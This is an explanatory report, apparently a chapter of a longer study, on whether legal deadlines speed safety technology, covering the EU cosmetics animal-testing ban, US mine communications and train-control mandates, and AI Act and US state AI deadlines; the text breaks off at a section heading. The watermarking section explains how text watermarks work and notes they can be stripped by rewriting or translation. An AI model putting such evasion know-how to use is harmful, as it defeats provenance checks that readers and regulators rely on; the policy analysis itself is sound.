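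Cosmetics companies would have saved little money by replacing the animal test for skin sensitisation, which cost about 4,000 euros. A cancer test on animals cost between 780,000 and 1.5 million euros and could take three years, so if cost were the main motive, companies should have made most progress on cancer. But large cosmetics companies carried out an average of 213 animal tests a year of the kinds covered by the 2013 ban, and 151 of those were for skin sensitisation, so this was the test they would most often have to do without. Scientists also understood the biology of skin sensitisation best, so this pattern does not prove that the ban directed the research.

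*Testing Human Skin and Respiratory Sensitizers* (2017) also attributes the larger companies' work on new tests to regulatory demands. In the Commission's consultation, both companies and animal welfare groups described the deadlines as an important spur to research. The industry said its research spending was linked to them, which carries some weight because it was asking for a postponement at the time. It argued that enforcing the ban without alternatives would reduce its income and leave less money for research.

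No total for private spending exists. One company told the Commission that it had spent 30 million euros over 25 years, another gave a total of 285 million dollars, and a third was spending 3 million euros a year on outside research. These figures do not show whether spending rose after 2003.

Public spending is better documented. The Commission provided about 238 million euros for research on alternatives between 2007 and 2011. Earlier EU projects had begun soon after the 2003 law, including ReProTect on reproductive toxicity in 2004 and Sens-it-iv on sensitisation in 2005. Governments had good reason to fund this research, because any company can use a method once the OECD publishes a guideline for it. The company that developed the method therefore gains little over its competitors, as with the easily copied inventions in Puller's model.

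The largest joint programme, SEURAT-1 ("Safety Evaluation Ultimately Replacing Animal Testing"), started late. It ran from 2011 to 2015 and was scheduled to end more than two years after the ban began. The Commission and the cosmetics industry each contributed 25 million euros. More than 70 research teams worked on six projects, which aimed to combine cell tests and computer models to predict repeated-dose toxicity.

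SEURAT-1's planners aimed to prove the main ideas behind a new method rather than deliver a finished replacement. One project, COSMOS, built a public database of toxicity studies and computer models for cosmetic ingredients. Other teams worked through case studies on how to judge a chemical's safety without new animal tests. In 2016 the EU began a successor, EU-ToxRisk, with about 30 million euros. Ten years later, the repeated-dose test still had no full replacement. The deadline had helped attract money for research on one, but the biology was too complex to solve in time.

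Public research continued after the ban took full effect. The Commission puts EU funding for alternatives at close to 1.5 billion euros over the two decades to 2026, or about 75 million a year, compared with about 48 million a year between 2007 and 2011. If the two totals cover the same kinds of work, spending has probably risen since the deadline passed. The totals do not measure whether companies cut their own research, as the industry had warned they would.

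A deadline also has limited effect on what happens after the research. The OECD accepted the three skin sensitisation tests between five and eleven years after they were first published. Companies could invent a test by 2013, but they could not validate it alone or make governments accept it. ECVAM had more than 50 staff working on alternatives by 2013, but two of the tests had only just completed its scientific review and the third had not yet done so.

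### What happened to animal testing

The number of animals that cosmetics companies used for testing in the EU fell from 8,988 in 2004 to 1,510 in 2008 and 344 in 2009. But the industry reported that in 2008 about 90 per cent of its testing already took place outside the EU. The Commission estimated that companies were using between 15,000 and 27,000 animals a year abroad. It expected the 2013 marketing ban to spare only some of them, because other countries still required animal tests.

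In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that a company may not use the results of animal tests to prove that a cosmetic is safe for sale in Europe if it did the tests after the ban's deadline in order to meet another country's cosmetics rules. A trade association for ingredient makers had brought the case in London on behalf of companies that wanted to sell in China and Japan. The ruling closed a way around the marketing ban, though a company could still test abroad and rely on other evidence in Europe.

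REACH created a harder conflict, because authorities could demand animal data on the same ingredients. In 2013 the European Commission considered that a company could run an animal test clearly required by another law and use the result for a cosmetic. It was stricter about ingredients used only in cosmetics. For those, it would presume that tests relevant to cosmetic safety were meant to meet the requirements of the cosmetics law.

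The European Chemicals Agency ordered the German company Symrise to do animal tests on two sunscreen ingredients that it had registered only for cosmetic use. Symrise argued that the cosmetics ban protected it from such orders, but in November 2023 the EU's General Court ruled that the ban did not remove its duties under REACH. A company that pays for a non-animal assessment of a new ingredient may therefore still have to test it on animals, which reduces the reward for developing alternatives. Pistollato, Madia and colleagues (2021), in *Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products*, contrast the outright ban for cosmetics with the gradual move away from animal tests under REACH.

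The exemptions in the cosmetics law had much less effect. A country could ask the European Commission to allow an animal test if a widely used ingredient raised a specific health concern and had no substitute. The Commission had received one such request by March 2013 and later reported that it had granted none.

Stopping the tests could have endangered consumers if companies had launched ingredients without good evidence of their safety. The Commission expected no such effect, because the law forbids the sale of any product whose safety the company can't demonstrate. However, European authorities don't approve most cosmetics before sale and check only a sample of those on the market, so they could miss a poor safety assessment. By 2013 the EU's scientific committee had also seen its first cases where it lacked the data to decide whether a substance was safe, and the Commission expected more.

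### A roadmap without an end date

More than 1.2 million people signed a petition, *Save Cruelty-Free Cosmetics*, asking the EU to protect the ban and end animal testing more widely. The European Commission promised a plan in 2023 and published it on 1 June 2026 as the *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments*. The plan covers 15 areas of law, including industrial chemicals, pesticides and medicines. It lists 22 actions and more than 30 recommendations for particular tests, but sets no date for ending animal testing. Mondaq's *The End Of Animal Testing?* (2026) points out that the plan does not bind companies. They will have new duties only if the EU changes the underlying laws, and the Commission has promised to make or propose the first changes by the end of 2029.

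In 2013 the Commission defended a fixed date partly because it kept up pressure to find alternatives. The new plan instead requires non-animal methods to protect people and the environment as well as current methods do before replacing them. Caution is easier to justify here than for cosmetics, because a patient may have no substitute for a new medicine, whereas shoppers can buy an existing face cream if a country cannot establish the safety of a new one.

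The European Commission admits that progress has been too slow. Laboratories in the EU used more than 15 million animals for tests required by regulators between 2015 and 2023, almost 40 per cent of them to assess the safety of chemicals. The Commission counts the replacement of animal tests for skin sensitisation as a success, but calls replacing repeated-dose and reproductive tests "highly challenging". Companies and other groups told the Commission that a lack of money for validation was holding back methods scientists had already developed.

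The plan therefore sets dates for several steps between a method's invention and its use. By the end of 2027, the Commission intends to publish a list of the methods regulators most need and to help revise the OECD's rules on validation. By 2028, it plans to publish its first figures on animals used outside the EU to meet European chemical safety laws.

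## Communication in coal mines and automatic train braking in the United States

The European Commission could enforce the cosmetics ban because shops still had plenty to sell. The US Congress had less freedom with its deadlines for safety equipment in coal mines and on railways, because enforcing them against an unprepared industry could have meant closing mines or stopping trains. Congress set both deadlines after fatal accidents. In June 2006 it gave coal mines three years to plan for wireless communication with miners underground. In October 2008 it gave railways until the end of 2015 to install equipment that stops a train when the driver makes a dangerous mistake. It funded research to help the mines, but left the railways to find most of the money themselves.

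### Why radio fails underground

In the first half of 2006, accidents at the Sago, Aracoma Alma and Darby coal mines killed 19 miners. *MINER Act Technology*, a review by government researchers (Snyder, Burr and colleagues, 2017), lists the problems that the new MINER Act addressed. For example, rescuers could not locate trapped miners or talk to them.

Rock and coal absorb ordinary radio signals, so a handheld radio works along a straight tunnel but not far around a corner. Signals at much lower frequencies pass through rock more easily but carry little information. Equipment must also be unable to ignite methane, which limits its power. Mines at the time used telephones, loudspeaking pager phones, handheld radios and leaky feeders. A leaky feeder is a cable that lets radio signals in and out along its length, so a miner near it can use a handset. The National Institute for Occupational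 Safety and Health (NIOSH) pointed out that all of these relied on cables and other parts that a disaster could destroy.

Government funding for mine safety research fell from about $140 million in 1979 to about $30 million in 1999, according to Novak's figures in Virginia Tech's *Thomas Novak testifies before U.S. Senate Committee on Mining Safety* (2006). The fall is too large to dismiss, even though Novak was arguing for more research money.

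### Three years and 23 million dollars

The Mine Improvement and New Emergency Response Act (MINER Act) became law on 15 June 2006. Within three years, every underground coal mine had to have an emergency plan that provided for a wireless two-way link to the surface and an electronic system for locating trapped miners. A mine that could not adopt these systems had to explain why and propose an alternative that came as close as possible to their usefulness and protection.

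Congress gave NIOSH $10 million in 2006 and $13 million in 2007 to develop mine safety technology and get it into use. Jeffery Kohler, who ran the institute's mining research, described the work to the Senate in *Two Years After the MINER Act* (2008). The $23 million also had to cover breathing equipment and laboratory repairs, so communications received only part of it.

The deadline influenced what kind of research NIOSH funded. According to its *Emergency Supplemental Appropriation*, the institute directed the first $10 million at technology that mines could use within 24 to 36 months. It therefore focused on finishing existing prototypes or adapting military and civilian equipment, and left longer-term research to another programme. By October 2007 NIOSH had awarded seven contracts for communications and tracking, as it told the Senate in *Current Mine Safety Disasters* (2007).

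One contractor improved the leaky feeder by giving the signal alternative routes in case an explosion cut the cable, and by adding batteries that would last between 8 and 96 hours. Another was developing a mesh network, in which small wireless units pass a signal from one to the next and route it around any that fail. NIOSH and the US Army were adapting a medium-frequency radio made by Kutta. Its signals travel along metal already in the mine, such as power lines, even when the lines are damaged. In tests, the signals travelled more than two miles.

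A through-the-earth system would send signals straight up through the rock, so it would need very little equipment that an explosion could destroy. Kohler thought it might be ready in a few years, after the June 2009 deadline. He expected most mines to need a combination of the other three systems to meet the deadline.

### Why the regulator accepted partly wired systems

In 2006, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which enforces the law, had defined a communication system as "wireless" only if it had no wired part underground where a fire or explosion might damage it. In January 2009, five months before the deadline, the agency concluded in *Guidance for Compliance with Post-Accident Two-Way Communications and Electronic Tracking Requirements* (2009) that fully wireless technology was not ready and probably would not be by June. It therefore told mines to use the clause that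 allowed alternatives, and named leaky feeder, mesh, Wi-Fi and medium-frequency systems as available technologies that might come close enough to fully wireless communication. It made no such concession for electronic tracking, because agency-approved systems were already on sale.

The alternatives still had to bring mines closer to the original goal, unlike the seat-belt interlocks that carmakers could fit instead of airbags. Miners needed cordless handsets, signals generally needed at least two routes to the surface, and fixed equipment usually needed 24 hours of standby power. Tracking systems had to locate a miner at the coal face to within 200 feet. MSHA estimated that installation at about 624 mines would cost $278 million in total, and upkeep $46 million a year.

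Nobody sold fully wireless systems, so mines could not have met a requirement to buy them. International Coal News reported that even the mining industry's trade association, which complained that the agency was rushing the guidance, agreed that it should take account of the state of the technology. MSHA (2009) explained that the 15 June deadline was for submitting a revised plan, not for having the equipment working.

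Snyder and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found every American underground coal mine had installed a communication system. Of these systems, 56 per cent used wireless units like those in a mesh and 44 per cent used leaky feeders. Every mine also had electronic tracking. Managers were more willing to pay for the systems because they could use them for everyday work.

Medium-frequency and through-the-earth systems reached the market after the deadline, and mines showed little interest in them. These systems could not carry enough traffic for daily use, and mines had already bought others that satisfied the regulator. The MINER Act required mines to update their plans every six months to reflect the latest technology on sale, but this created little demand for a second system. In March 2014 MSHA (2014) still described the communication systems in use as including equipment underground. Public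 money had helped produce the systems most likely to survive an explosion, but few miners had them.

It is also hard to know how well the installed systems would work after an explosion. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that judging whether a tracking system would survive one is difficult and partly subjective, especially near the coal face.

### How positive train control works

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators found that text messages had distracted the driver. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, signed the following month, required positive train control by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic materials. Two reports by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, *Rail Safety* (2010) and *Positive Train Control*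 (2013), describe how the system works and the railways' progress.

A control centre sends each locomotive's computer permission to enter a stretch of track, along with the speed limits. Units beside the track report the signals and the position of the switches, which guide trains from one track to another. The computer finds the train's location by satellite or from devices in the track, looks up the route in a database and keeps recalculating the safe speed. If the train approaches a red signal or a slower section too fast, most systems first warn the driver. If the driver does not slow down enough, the computer applies the brakes.

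The law required the system to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a work zone, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position. It let railways choose their own technology, as long as the system kept working when trains passed from one company's track to another's.

### What the railways still had to invent

The basic idea was old, and since the 1960s Japan had used equipment that stops a train at a red signal. The American railway Burlington Northern ran a more advanced system on 250 miles of track in Minnesota from 1987 to 1993, and its successor BNSF worked on another with Union Pacific in 1994. Cost and immature technology kept both from spreading. BNSF tried again in the early 2000s and won conditional federal approval in 2006. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, began installing a system between Washington and Boston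 in 2000 because the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had ordered it to.

Freight companies could not simply buy one of the passenger systems. About 13,000 miles of the freight track that the law covered had no signals for such a system to read, and trains from dozens of companies had to work with the same equipment. GAO reported that the railways needed more than 20 major components, many of which nobody had developed before 2008. They included new data radios and a central server to link control centres with trains, which most of the large freight companies did not expect to have in final form until 2014. Some components worked in the laboratory but behaved differently on the track, so engineers had to find the fault and test again. This development work was demanding, but unlike replacing the hardest animal tests, it did not depend on a scientific discovery.

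The rest of the work was installation. The railways had to equip 18,000 locomotives, put 38,000 units beside the track and install or replace 12,000 signals. By the end of 2012 they had installed about a third of the trackside units and fully equipped less than 1 per cent of the locomotives.

The deadline also influenced the design, which shows how a tight deadline can favour the quickest solution over one that would be worth more later. Railways told GAO that they added the new equipment to their existing signals because this was more feasible by 2015 than replacing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2013) describes a more ambitious system that would also have let lines carry more trains and saved fuel. No American railway was installing it, partly because of its cost and partly because of doubts about finishing even the simpler system by 2015.

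### Obstacles and extensions

Commuter railways struggled to obtain the radio frequencies they needed. The Federal Communications Commission then asked railways to stop building radio towers that had not been through environmental review, which includes notifying Native American tribes. FRA officials had not foreseen this. The industry relied on a few suppliers, partly because few engineers understood both railways and the new technology. FRA had ten specialists and one supervisor to examine the safety plans of 37 railways, and expected each review to take six to nine months.

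The railways also stood to gain little. Their trade associations estimated that the system would cost freight companies about $8 billion and commuter lines at least $2 billion. GAO reports that FRA estimated the safety benefits at $440 million to $674 million over 20 years. The industry told Congress that the system would bring no business benefits.

By 2013 BNSF was the only one of the four largest freight companies that expected to finish on time, which it credited to its earlier research. Members of Congress had been proposing extensions since 2011. In 2015 GAO found that about two thirds of railways needed one to five more years. Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension* adds that the big freight companies were pressing hard for a postponement. Only months earlier, an Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia had killed eight people, and safety experts believed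 the system would have prevented it.

On 29 October 2015, two months before the deadline, Congress moved it to 31 December 2018. A railway that met six conditions could have up to two more years, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The conditions included having installed all the equipment and acquired the radio frequencies.

As the theory of regulatory hold-up predicts, Congress extended the deadline when the industry was not ready to meet it. But the railways had not delayed their work to force an extension. They had spent about $2.8 billion on automatic braking by the end of 2012, before Congress granted any extension.

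Railway Age's *100% PTC* reports that the largest freight companies had automatic braking running on 98.5 per cent of their required route miles by the end of 2019. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that it was operating on all 57,536 required miles. The agency had certified every system, and railways reported that their trains could use one another's systems.

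Certification shows that the equipment meets the technical requirements, but it will take longer to learn from accident records how many lives it saves, because train accidents killed about ten people a year between 2003 and 2012. About 95 per cent of deaths on American railways involve road crossings or trespassers, which the system does not address.

### Comparing the two deadlines

| | Coal mines | Railways |
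| --- | --- | --- |
| Public money | $23 million to develop safety technology and bring it into use | Grants of up to $50 million a year authorised for 2009–13, to support installation |
| Estimated cost to the industry | $278 million, plus upkeep | About $10 billion |
| Suppliers | Several competing technologies, but a small market | Few firms, with limited capacity |
| Requirement | Wireless link and tracking, or the nearest alternative | Four functions, on every company's track |
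| Early steps | A backup telephone or equivalent; plans updated every six months | Plans by April 2010; conditions to meet by the end of 2018 |
| Penalty | Fines, and closure of mines that did not pay them | Fines |

NIOSH's budget was equal to about 8 per cent of what mines would spend on installation, while the railway grants would have covered about 2.5 per cent of the industry's cost even if Congress had paid them in full. Public research money made particular sense for mines because they are too small a market to attract much private investment in specialised equipment. But Snyder and colleagues write that private funding was already sufficient for tracking systems that read an electronic tag as a miner walks past. The deadline may have been enough to attract investors where other industries had already developed most of the technology.

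The railway law specified the required result more clearly, but in both cases regulators used up part of the time allowed. FRA issued its main rule in January 2010 and changed it in 2012. MSHA had other rules to write under the MINER Act and did not always finish them on time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). MSHA's final guidance on communications left mines and manufacturers five months to adjust their plans.

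Neither law penalised lateness heavily at first. MSHA's *MINER Act* explains that the act increased fines and let the government close a mine that did not pay them. However, a mine with a good reason for not using wireless equipment was not breaking the law. The railway law also authorised fines, but they were a weak threat while most of the industry was going to be late. The 2015 extension changed this because each railway had to meet the conditions itself to get two more years, and could no longer count on others being equally unprepared. The conditions also included an intermediate deadline for installing equipment, whereas the original law had required only plans before the final deadline.

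### What would have happened without the dates

Safety investigators had asked for something like positive train control since about 1970, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020). Most American railways operated without it for almost forty years. Their trials show that they were willing to do some research, but they twice decided against installing it widely. They would probably have decided the same again in 2008, because the costs were so far above the expected benefits.

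An earlier accident supports this. In January 2005 a train in Graniteville, South Carolina, ran through a switch left in the wrong position, and the crash released a toxic gas that contributed to nine deaths. Positive train control would have prevented the crash. That March FRA issued rules that let railways install such systems voluntarily. By the time of the Chatsworth crash three and a half years later, freight companies still had only limited pilot projects. That is a short time for railway engineering, but neither the deaths nor the voluntary rules had led to a national programme.

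The deadline therefore probably brought installation forward by many years, while its effect on research was narrower. Companies already knew how to stop a train automatically, but they lacked a reason to develop a common standard, because a standard is of little use to one railway unless the others install compatible equipment. Once they all had to comply, the four largest freight companies set up a committee to write one. Some companies might eventually have acted without a law because of cheaper computers and satellite positioning, and BNSF had already started.

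It is harder to judge what would have happened in mines without the federal deadline, because the deadline, the research money and new state laws all followed the same accidents. Some mines would probably have bought better radio systems anyway to help with daily work. Equipment that is useful only in an emergency had a poor record of improvement. Snyder and colleagues write that miners' emergency breathing devices had hardly advanced in more than 30 years, while firefighters and other workers had received several new generations of theirs. Progress could be slow even with public money. In 2008 Kohler expected a device with replaceable oxygen canisters to be on sale by early 2009. Eight years after that date, NIOSH's next generation of such devices was still at the prototype stage.

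## Legal deadlines for AI safety measures

Legislators have sometimes set deadlines for AI safety measures before engineers agreed on how to tell whether a system was safe, whereas the railways knew what their new equipment had to do. The most ambitious of these laws is the EU's AI Act, published in July 2024. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The Act also requires companies to mark text, pictures and sound that their systems generate, and it sets rules for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT.

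In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table gives the main dates, from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Requirement | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems used on their own | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
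| Marking, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

### What the high-risk rules left engineers to work out

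The Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure, to keep records and to let people oversee it. It does not specify how robust the system must be or how to measure robustness. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write technical standards, or agreed specifications, that are meant to fill this gap. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but then each has to devise its own evidence.

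Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain why such standards are hard to write. A standard needs a test that independent laboratories can repeat with the same result, but an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Developers also update their models often, so a result may soon be out of date. A general standard can describe the test but cannot set the pass mark, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use. For example, a rate of missed cases that may be tolerable when screening for offensive posts is not tolerable when screening for tumours.

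Bisconti and Galisai suggest laboratories should check whether a measured property, such as the error rate, stays stable under controlled changes, and report how much it varies. Scientists had a similar task when they validated replacements for animal tests on cosmetics.

Some groundwork existed before the Act. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) cites a 2020 checklist from an EU expert group, 2021 criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's information security office, and a 2023 American framework for managing AI risks. Testing and auditing companies have also been preparing. TÜV AI Lab, PwC and others are working on a voluntary German quality standard for systems outside the high-risk category.

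### A timetable shorter than usual

In May 2023 the Commission requested the standards by the end of April 2025, about 23 months later. Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months for a European standard, counted from the request. This request covered ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, and the experts had to begin more than a year before the Act was final.

Kilian and colleagues counted about 35 pieces of work and more than 300 experts. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith says he thinks some published counts of the standards are too high, but he describes the committee as the largest anyone in the field has seen. He attributes the delay to a shortage of resources, difficulty reaching consensus and the need to write standards on matters where no state of the art existed. The Commission extended the deadline to August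 2025, and the standards bodies missed that too.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, people involved in the drafting said this was likely to seriously harm standardisation. The measures saved time partly by removing checks, which could make the standards less reliable.

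The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026 and, according to Digital Policy Alert, took legal effect on 14 October. It describes how a company should organise its quality control, including who is responsible, what to document and how to manage a system after release. International standards already covered much of this, so the experts did not need a new way to measure an AI system's behaviour. The other standards were still in development in October 2026, so the one that needed the least invention was ready first, as with the replacements for animal tests.

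### Hold-up or underestimation

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said standards and guidelines had to be ready before the high-risk rules applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

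Some of the evidence points to regulatory hold-up. TRT World mentions reports that large American and European technology companies had lobbied to ease the Act. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. Kilian and colleagues write that large American technology and consulting companies often made up the majority on standards committees. Companies that stood to gain from a delay were therefore helping to write the standards, and the delay was justified by the lack of those standards.

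They also had reason to expect a delay. The EU had postponed its medical device rules by a year in 2020, and in March 2025 Kilian and colleagues mentioned postponing the AI Act as a last resort but warned companies not to rely on it.

But the original timetable looks too short even if everyone had worked as fast as they could. Governments were also late. The Act let the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies missed their deadline. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late arrival of those specifications, official guidance and national authorities, as well as to the missing standards. The Commission published draft guidance on which systems count as high-risk only on 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. Companies could hardly have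 caused that delay by holding back their own research.

Firms also had a legitimate reason to wait, because a company that designed its own proof of compliance in 2025 might have had to redo it once the standards appeared. In interviews with 23 organisations, Kilian and colleagues found that companies expected about six months between the final standards and the deadline but needed at least twelve. The interviews may overstate the difficulty, since Kilian sits on the board of an AI industry association, but they suggest that many companies wanted the standards sooner.

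Underestimation therefore explains the missing standards better than hold-up does. There is no direct evidence that committee members slowed the work on purpose. Hold-up theory is more useful for explaining what governments did next. They decided that enforcing the date would do too much harm because industry was unprepared, and companies may remember this as the new dates approach.

The new dates do avoid one weakness of the Commission's proposal. The high-risk duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that Parliament and the Council rejected this link and fixed the dates. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Under the Commission's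 plan, companies on the committee would also have had a reason to delay the standards, because this could have delayed their duties. With fixed dates, slow work only leaves them less time to prepare, unless they can win another change in the law.

The Omnibus keeps an exception for older products. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes. The exception is less useful for software that needs frequent updates than for a machine that stays the same for years.

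### How companies mark AI-generated content

Article 50 of the Act requires companies to mark generated text, images, sound and video so that software can recognise them as artificial. ChannelNews' *AI Act* explains that the marks must be effective and robust as far as possible, given their cost and the state of the art. A company can therefore comply even if nobody can make a mark that survives every attempt to remove it. This makes the rule less technology-forcing than the American exhaust limits of 1970. The rule may also create a ratchet effect, because once one company shows that a tougher mark is affordable, the authorities can expect more of every company.

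One of the two main methods of identifying a file as AI-generated is signed metadata, a record attached to the file. The company adds a cryptographic signature so that software can detect any later change to the record. The most common format is C2PA, which technology and media companies developed together. The record is easy to lose because a screenshot copies the picture without it.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes changes to an image that people cannot see but a detector can find, even after cropping or compression, according to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026).

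A text watermark has to be in the choice of words, because text has no pixels to alter. Suppose a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at every step, and the model slightly favours one group. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would come from the favoured group. If a detector with the key finds 130, the chance of ordinary writing containing that many is less than one in 50,000. An ordinary 20-word message would reach the same proportion, with at least 13 favoured words, about 13 per cent of the time, so the method works poorly on short texts. According to Infostart, a user can also destroy the pattern by rewriting the text, translating it into another language and back, or passing it through a model on their own computer.

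Under the Commission's code of practice for marking, companies should use both methods where the format allows, because the methods fail in different ways. The final version appeared on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duty began. On 8 July the Commission judged the code an adequate way to show compliance. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show that its own approach meets the law, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

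### Invention before the law, adoption around the date

Most of the technology is older than the Act. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies founded the C2PA group in 2021 and published its first specification in 2022. Researchers at the University of Maryland described a text watermark much like the one above in January 2023. Google launched SynthID for images that August, weeks after several large AI companies promised the White House they would develop such tools. The Act's marking deadline cannot have started this work, though some companies may have expected regulation.

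A rise in the number of research papers before the deadline would not show that the law had an effect, because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew both researchers and legislators to the problem and could have caused the rise by itself.

The deadline had more influence on whether companies used the tools they already had. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had held back a working text watermark for about a year. In a company survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival product did not. A rule that covers all the rivals removes much of the risk of losing users to them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in August 2026, as the European duty began, Anthropic explained how it would mark text written by its model Claude. It also reports that experts rejected claims that watermarks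 make AI writing worse.

*Missing the Mark*, a 2025 study by Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, examined 50 widely used image generators well before the deadline. It found that 38 per cent had adequate machine-readable marking and 18 per cent had adequate visible labels for deepfakes. A company that can add a mark quickly has little reason to do so a year early, so these low figures do not show that the deadline failed. Repeating the study now that the transition has ended would show how many companies were only waiting for the date. The repeat would also need to check whether the marks survive ordinary copying and editing.

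China set a much shorter deadline. In March 2025 it published labelling rules that took effect on 1 September, along with a compulsory national standard on how to comply. The rules require visible labels on much generated content and hidden labels in file metadata, but only encourage watermarks. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Douyin introduced labelling features around the start date. Six months was realistic because the government asked for technology that already existed and finished the standard before the period began. The EU, by contrast, left less than two months between its final code and the deadline for new systems.

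California's AI Transparency Act, signed in September 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and sound, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. The law does not cover text, which is the hardest to mark. It was due to take effect in January 2026, but in October 2025 the state delayed it to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty began.

The European ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent came with less than five months' notice. A provider whose image tool could foreseeably produce such images must have adequate safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) gives examples from the law, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Developers already used all of these, so the deadline required them only to apply them well. The ban is stricter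 about results than the marking rule, because the safeguards must reliably prevent the images. A provider that relied only on its terms of use would struggle to show that those terms did so.

### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. It has not requested standards for these duties. Companies can instead follow another code of practice, which independent experts drafted in about ten months and the Commission published in July 2025, three weeks before the duties began.

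The EU kept this date even though no standards existed, so the lack of standards did not by itself force it to postpone the high-risk rules. But far fewer companies develop large models than high-risk systems. Most large-model developers have the staff to work from a code, while many providers of high-risk systems are small companies. A code is also legally weaker than a standard, because following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

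The deadline probably did not start safety testing of these models, because the largest developers were already running such tests and publishing some of the results. The law made this voluntary testing a duty and gave regulators the right to ask about it. The Commission's AI Office has since been working out with the code's signatories what the duty involves. According to Uuk, the office explained at a meeting in July 2026 that studying how people use a model after release can be part of the required monitoring, because tests before release do not reveal everything.

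Participants at the same meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses. Under these clauses, a company could consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors had done so, on the grounds that its own model would add little further danger. The AI Office said that companies could invoke the clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. Still, a loosely applied clause could weaken the incentive to research safety measures, because a company would have less to lose from being unprepared if its rival were unprepared too.

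### Reporting and audits in American states

American states have mostly required documents and reports from the largest developers. A California law in force since January 2026 requires them to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law requires a particular safeguard or a new technology. Companies that already publish safety plans can comply largely by checking those plans against the law and setting up a way to report incidents on time.

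Illinois will require audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and kept proper records, much as they would for any other quality system, and EN 18286 offers a template for this. Judging whether the tests were good enough to reveal a dangerous model is harder, because the methods are still immature. Auditors may therefore be ready by then to certify a company's procedures but not the safety of its models.

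European assessors also lack the standards they need to judge AI systems consistently. The Omnibus provides for a list of codes that will show which types of system each approved assessment body is competent to examine, but these codes will not replace the missing standards.

The state dates are also less secure than the European ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer has little reason to abandon a reporting system it already uses for California, but an auditing company thinking of hiring and training specialists for Illinois has to consider whether the requirement will survive until 2028.

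## Whether deadlines would speed research on AI safety

Most of the AI deadlines now in law require companies to produce documents or to supply tools that already existed. They therefore offer little evidence about whether deadlines speed harder research, such as how to ensure that a very capable model follows its instructions when nobody is checking. Proposals to force that kind of research use different triggers. Legislators can set a calendar date, as the EU and several American states have done. They can set a capability threshold, which requires stated safeguards once a model reaches a measured level of ability, whatever the date. Or they can halt development until someone shows that a safeguard works.

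### Dates, thresholds and halts

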